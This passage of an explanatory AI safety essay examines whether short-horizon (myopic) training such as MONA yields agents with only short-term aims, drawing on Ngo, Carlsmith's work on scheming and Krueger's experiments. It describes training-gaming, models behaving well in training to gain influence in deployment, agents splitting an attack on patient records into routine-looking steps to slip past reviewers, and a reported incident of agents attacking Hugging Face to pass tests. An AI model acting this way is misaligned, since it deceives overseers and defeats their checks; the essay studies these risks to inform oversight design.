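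If the judges catch 90 out of 100 faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. To be 95% confident that the judges miss fewer than 1%, the designers would need to test them on about 300 faults and see none missed. The test also needs enough clean runs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) calculates that, for a checker who rarely raises false alarms, going from 100 clean cases to 400 cuts the error in a standard measure of detection ability by about a third. A test with this many day-long runs would be very expensive.

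Asking the same AI judge to assess the same work again adds little new data. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it ran three times on each of 24 models, and all three verdicts on each model were the same, so there were only 24 independent results. The flaw it missed was the smallest of its type, which is a reason to plant flaws of several sizes.

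The designers should choose a minimum catch rate before the test and lengthen the step only while the lower end of the plausible range stays above that minimum. With a minimum of 80%, the hypothetical judges would pass at an hour and fail at a day, so the designers would try two and four hours next. They would also have to repeat the test as training changes the agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of the new agent's work.

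For faults that prepare a later hack, the designers should compare the judges' approval scores as well as their flags. The judges don't have to recognise the lax checklist as a trick, as long as they score it below the strict one. If they consistently score it higher at some step length, that length is too long even if they catch 95% of the other faults, because training would reward the agent every time it wrote the lax checklist.

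## Does short-horizon training produce an agent with only short-term aims?

Even if the judges pass their test and the designers choose one-hour steps, the designers still assume in their threat model that the agent has little reason to pursue plans that pay off after the hour ends. An hourly reward gives the agent no credit for such plans, but an agent can have aims that its training never rewarded.

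In his interview with Lindner, Filan distinguished bad behaviour that training rewarded from bad behaviour by a model that has harmful aims from the start and pretends to be well-behaved during training. Lindner agreed that MONA mostly addresses the first kind. The theorem about control incentives has the same limit, since it covers what training gives an agent reason to influence but not what the agent might want anyway.

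"Short-sighted" can describe an agent's training, its thinking or its goals. Suppose a newspaper pays a forecaster today to predict next month's weather. Her pay is immediate and she thinks a month ahead, but she may not care whether it rains. The iron-supplement agent can have a one-hour reward horizon and still work out how a search will affect the evening's write-up. It has a long-term goal only if it would give up some of this hour's reward to get the write-up it wants. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted agents as a possible route to safe AI, warns that myopic training isn't enough to produce myopic thinking, and says it is unclear exactly what myopic thinking is.

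### Ngo's argument that approval rewards long-term thinking

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that myopic training doesn't inherently affect whether an agent plans for the long term. An overseer who scores the agent's first hour by its usefulness to the whole day is estimating the day's results, and the agent can score higher by estimating them too. If the overseer's estimates are perfect, the one-step agent has the same best policy as one trained with ordinary RL, as the theorem about ideal approval showed.

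Ngo pointed out that the conversion also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any approval score for taking action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. We can then define a reward

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where the subtracted term is zero at the last step. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards has the same best policy as a one-step agent that maximises M. The subtraction cancels the credit an agent would otherwise get for reaching a state where high approval is easy to earn.

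For example, suppose a broad search at nine o'clock gets an approval of 6 and leads to a state where the best next action gets 8. A narrow search gets 4 and leads to a state where the best next action gets 12. The work ends after the second action, and there is no discounting.

| First action | One-step approval | Sum of raw approvals | Sum of converted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search | 6 | 6 + 8 = 14 | (6 − 8) + 8 = 6 |
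| Narrow search | 4 | 4 + 12 = 16 | (4 − 12) + 12 = 4 |

The one-step agent and a full-horizon agent with the converted rewards both choose the broad search. So we can't tell whether an agent reasons about the distant future just from knowing that developers trained it myopically.

The middle column shows why the horizon can still matter a lot. With the raw scores, the full-horizon agent chooses the narrow search. The MONA experiments were a comparison of this kind, since both methods received identical scores and only the horizon changed. Ngo's equivalence holds only if someone changes the reward along with the horizon.

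It also assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. Ngo accepted that if an agent could raise its score by tampering at some later point, ordinary RL would push it to reach that point, while myopic training wouldn't do so systematically. But Ngo thought an agent was very unlikely to discover such tampering by chance. An agent that managed it would probably have intended to, in which case designers need to prevent that intention from forming.

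Ngo also doubted that an overseer could be far-sighted enough to train a capable agent without being open to manipulation. To approve the right bolts for a rocket, the overseer has to foresee their use months in advance. An overseer who can predict the agent's work in that much detail can probably predict its propaganda too, and be swayed by it. An overseer with less foresight would be safer, but couldn't train the agent to build the rocket.

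### What is training likely to find?

MONA doesn't dispute that a far-sighted or manipulative policy could be optimal, but argues that training is unlikely to reach one. The reason, as Lindner argued to Filan, is that the first steps of a hack will probably look worse to the overseer than a plan people understand.

This reply depends partly on whether the overseer's mistakes are independent. Suppose a dangerous plan needs the overseer to approve ten bad steps, and each has a 10% chance of being approved. If the mistakes are independent, the whole plan is approved about once in ten billion attempts, but if a single misconception causes all ten, it is approved once in ten. Ngo's argument gives some reason to expect that the mistakes will often share a cause, since the same overseer judges every step by where it seems to lead. The reply is therefore more convincing when different people judge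 the steps, or when each step brings new evidence that could correct a misconception.

Farquhar and colleagues add in the blog post on MONA that foresight supplied by an overseer is much easier to understand and control than foresight an agent develops on its own during training, because an agent trained with the overseer's foresight has an incentive to use only strategies that made sense to someone.

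Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that short-horizon training guarantees short-term aims. During a single step, an agent might reason about its own goals and how it was built, then choose an action that commits it to pursuing those goals in later steps. Reinforcement learning wouldn't reward it for this, but training might select, for other reasons, the kind of agent that is inclined to do it. Farquhar and colleagues don't think this will necessarily happen, but they call it a reasonable concern and credit Ngo for much of it. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its RL training doesn't directly encourage.

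A commenter on the post compared a MONA agent to a society in which each generation looks after only itself. Such a generation can still try to restrict what its successors do, or to stop them from restricting later generations. A co-author hoped there would be little conflict of this kind, because the overseer is supposed to support long-term plans, but thought a bad enough overseer could cause it.

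### Goals that extend past the reward

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith separates what training pressures a model to do from what the model ends up wanting. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action in which the action's consequences can directly affect how training changes the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't be longer than six months, since training can't respond to anything that happens later. It can also be much shorter. For a MONA agent with hourly steps, it is an hour, even if each run lasts a day.

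Developers can misjudge the time horizon of training. Calling each conversation or game an episode doesn't guarantee that training ignores everything after it. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that learns to predict the next word. Its horizon might seem to be one word, but the usual architecture gives it an incentive to prepare for later words as well.

Suppose a model earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to maximise coins over the next ten minutes, but it could also learn to maximise coins over all time. If both goals lead to the same behaviour for ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the shorter one. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years. It can't have selected people for how their actions affect the world in a trillion years, but some people care about those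 effects anyway.

Training can correct a long-term goal when the goal lowers the model's reward. Suppose the model in the example can spend 5 coins on a machine that will produce 20 coins an hour later. A model that wants coins over all time buys the machine and ends the ten minutes with 5 fewer coins, so training makes the purchase less likely. If the reward covered two hours, the purchase would make a profit of 15 coins and training would reinforce it. A shorter horizon therefore gives training more chances to correct long-term goals, but only if such investments come up during training.

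Even then, a model that understood its situation might leave the machine alone so that training wouldn't change its goal. Carlsmith calls this kind of behaviour training-gaming. A model with a long-term goal could also earn more reward than one with a short-term goal, for example if the long-term goal were simpler and left the model more capacity for collecting coins.

### Long episodes and short ones

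Carlsmith considers two ways developers might train for long-term tasks. One is to use long but limited episodes, perhaps of a month. Training would still put no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens after the month, and it would penalise a model that gave up reward within the month for the sake of the distant future, unless the model was gaming its training.

Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make goals that outlast them somewhat more likely. A model trained over a month would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. If it acquired a longer-term goal, it would already have many of the habits needed to pursue that goal. Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model used to caring about a month or a year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one used to five minutes.

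The other way is to train a long-term planner on short episodes. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, so it might reward actions that look likely to increase that profit. This closely resembles MONA. The model may learn only to aim for its evaluators' approval, or it may acquire profit itself as a goal. In the second case, how far ahead the model's goals extend depends mainly on how far ahead the evaluators look, and isn't limited by the length of the episode.

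Evaluators who can't see the real results may also have trouble telling different long-term goals apart. Carlsmith imagines an evaluator who can see that a model's actions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will harm outsiders. That evaluator would give the model the same score whether or not its goals involved harming outsiders. Accurate evaluators who are hard to manipulate help with a different problem, because a model that wants what they want may do as well as one that spends its time working out how to impress them.

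Carlsmith concludes that both approaches make an agent more likely to develop goals that could motivate scheming. A designer choosing a step length must therefore trade one risk against the other, because longer steps give the agent practice at optimising over long periods, while shorter steps make each score depend more on forecasts. In a month-long project with hour-long steps, the overseer is almost always rewarding actions for their expected later effects. The risk of long-term aims is probably lowest when the task itself is short, such as fixing a small bug, because rewarding the immediate result may then be enough.

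### Other routes to long-term aims

Language models learn from text by people who save for retirement and plan careers, so a model could pick up long-term aims by imitating them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model can plan in this way without being trained to, just as a system that predicts one token at a time can write a coherent paragraph. Later training with a short reward horizon corrects an imitated aim only when acting on that aim lowers the current reward. But a model that plays a far-sighted character in one conversation may have no long-term aims in the next.

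Long-term goals may also be simpler than short-term ones, because "collect coins until ten past nine" includes a deadline that "collect coins" doesn't. Training may favour the simpler goal when both earn the same reward. Cutting the horizon from a day to an hour wouldn't do much to change this, because a goal limited to either period still needs a deadline. Carlsmith doubts that "five minutes" is meaningfully simpler than "a month".

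An agent with purely short-term goals could still behave as though it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that can press a button to gain 1 unit of reward in this episode, but doing so takes 10 units from the agent in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the current episode might refrain anyway, if it reasons that its predecessor thinks the same way and so probably made the same choice. By this reasoning, refraining gives up 1 unit to avoid losing 10.

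An agent's uncertainty about its situation can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button makes every agent after step 1,000 lose 10 units, and the agent doesn't know which step it is on. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, its expected loss is greater than 1 and it has a selfish reason not to press. Similarly, an agent that can't tell training from deployment might behave well in training to gain something it could get only in deployment.

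Training can discourage agents from acting on either line of reasoning, even though a shorter horizon doesn't refute them. Whatever an agent's predecessor did, pressing the button earns 1 more unit than not pressing it. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects common RL methods to teach reward-seeking agents not to cooperate in such cases, if they meet similar enough situations in training. The commenter is less confident about cases where an agent is unsure whether it is in training or deployment, because the pressure not to cooperate may be weak or absent there.

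### Krueger and colleagues' experiments

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether training that looks myopic really is. Besides the content recommender described earlier, they used simple agents in a repeated game based on the prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an agent that each day can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Each day is a separate episode, so an agent trained only on the current day's reward should take the 1.

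Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes choices more likely when they are followed by high reward, learned to act selfishly. Other agents were trained with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings and, in this experiment, excluded rewards from later episodes. In the plots that Carlsmith reproduces, three of these agents also learned to act selfishly, but two cooperated almost 90% of the time.

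This can happen if an agent tends to repeat itself. Suppose it does the same as the day before 90% of the time and cooperates on half its days. When it cooperates, it has received a gift from the day before 90% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9. When it acts selfishly, it gets 1 for itself but has received a gift only 10% of the time, so its average reward is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. An agent that compares these averages will prefer to cooperate, even though cooperating always earns it 1 less that day. If it instead chose each day's action independently with fixed odds, gifts would be equally common before both actions, and acting selfishly would earn 1 more on average.

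Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, in which developers train many agents and keep or copy the most successful. One form of it selected for cooperation too. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and developers keep whichever does best in the last game. This selection would favour an agent that sacrificed early games to do better in the last one, even if its ordinary training treated each game separately.

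A shorter reward horizon doesn't block this route, just as in the example of the team that keeps whichever version had the best month. But Carlsmith notes that such selection may influence an agent's aims much less than the training within each run does. A team with five versions can choose only among the aims those five already have, whereas ordinary training adjusts each version many times.

These agents were very simple, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how often a language model would behave this way. They are mainly useful for checking the training method. Before relying on a one-hour horizon, a team could run a small agent through the same training code and see whether it gives up reward now to get more in a later episode.

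### Do current models have aims that outlast their tasks?

The most direct test would be to train copies of the same language model over short and long horizons, then offer each copy choices between a reward now and a benefit that arrives after both horizons have ended. Researchers would need to vary whether the model believed it was in training, since a model hiding a long-term aim would act short-sightedly whenever it expected training to change it.

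Some recent research examines a related question: whether models pursue whatever their grader rewards. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model resembles a medical classifier that gets the right answers by recognising which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of disease.

A reward-seeking model may want approval for its own sake or to protect another objective, perhaps by avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The first kind of model may have no aim beyond its next score, while the second has a long-term aim. Both would try to earn high scores on short tasks, so success on those tasks is little evidence of which kind a developer has trained. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a 2026 follow-up to that work, lists as an open problem whether reward-seeking models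 are harder to align. According to the paper, the strongest reason for concern is models that please their overseers now to achieve something else later.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) generalises this difficulty by describing three broad families of motivation that could each produce the behaviour training selects for. "Fitness-seekers" want to be selected and deployed, or want something closely tied to that, such as reward. "Schemers" want the influence that deployment gives them so they can use it for other ends. "Kludges" are collections of other motivations that happen to produce well-adapted behaviour together.

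The agents' behavior in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits short-term aims fairly well, since they seem mainly to have been trying to get a passing score on their current test. They also left messages that helped other agents, but this doesn't require a long-term goal, since an agent can benefit from a shared message board during its own task. Without a comparison between models trained over short and long horizons, the incident can't show whether a shorter horizon would have changed the agents' aims.

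The gold-coin argument shows that short-horizon training can leave a long-term aim in place, and the 2020 experiments show that some apparently myopic algorithms reward cooperation with the future. Neither shows how often a language model trained on hour-long tasks would acquire a long-term aim, so the size of the risk remains uncertain.

### Plans that don't fit inside the step

Using a threat model to set the maximum step length limits the agent's opportunity to cause harm, and much of that protection doesn't depend on what the agent wants. If the hypothetical hospital agent really needs 133 minutes to destroy the patient records, it can't finish within a 50-minute step, even if its aims are long-term.

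A long-term aim makes it more likely that the steps will add up to an attack. If the agent cares only about its current score, they would do so only by accident. An agent that wants to destroy the records next week could deliberately split the attack into steps that each look like routine maintenance.

Suppose the agent spreads the attack over three steps, and reviewers have a 60% chance of recognising each of the two unfinished pieces. If the reviews are independent, reviewers stop the attack 84% of the time. Now suppose the agent uses eleven steps, and each of the ten unfinished pieces is so small that reviewers have only a 10% chance of recognising it. They would stop this attack about 65% of the time, despite doing five times as many reviews. Shortening the steps further might not help, because an agent with a long-term aim can also make the pieces smaller.

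Deleting the agent's notes between steps would make such a plan harder to continue, but might not stop it. An agent with the same aim could work out the same plan again from the half-finished work. If copies of the agent share a memory, a copy that acquired a long-term aim could also pass it to the others after training, when no reward horizon applies.

The designers should therefore also check their threat model assuming that the agent's aim lasts as long as its deployment. The agent could then accumulate the 133 minutes over several steps, so the 50-minute limit protects the records only if reviewers can recognise an unfinished attack. If they can't, the designers have to rely on protections that hold across steps, such as removing permissions or capping the agent's total effects.
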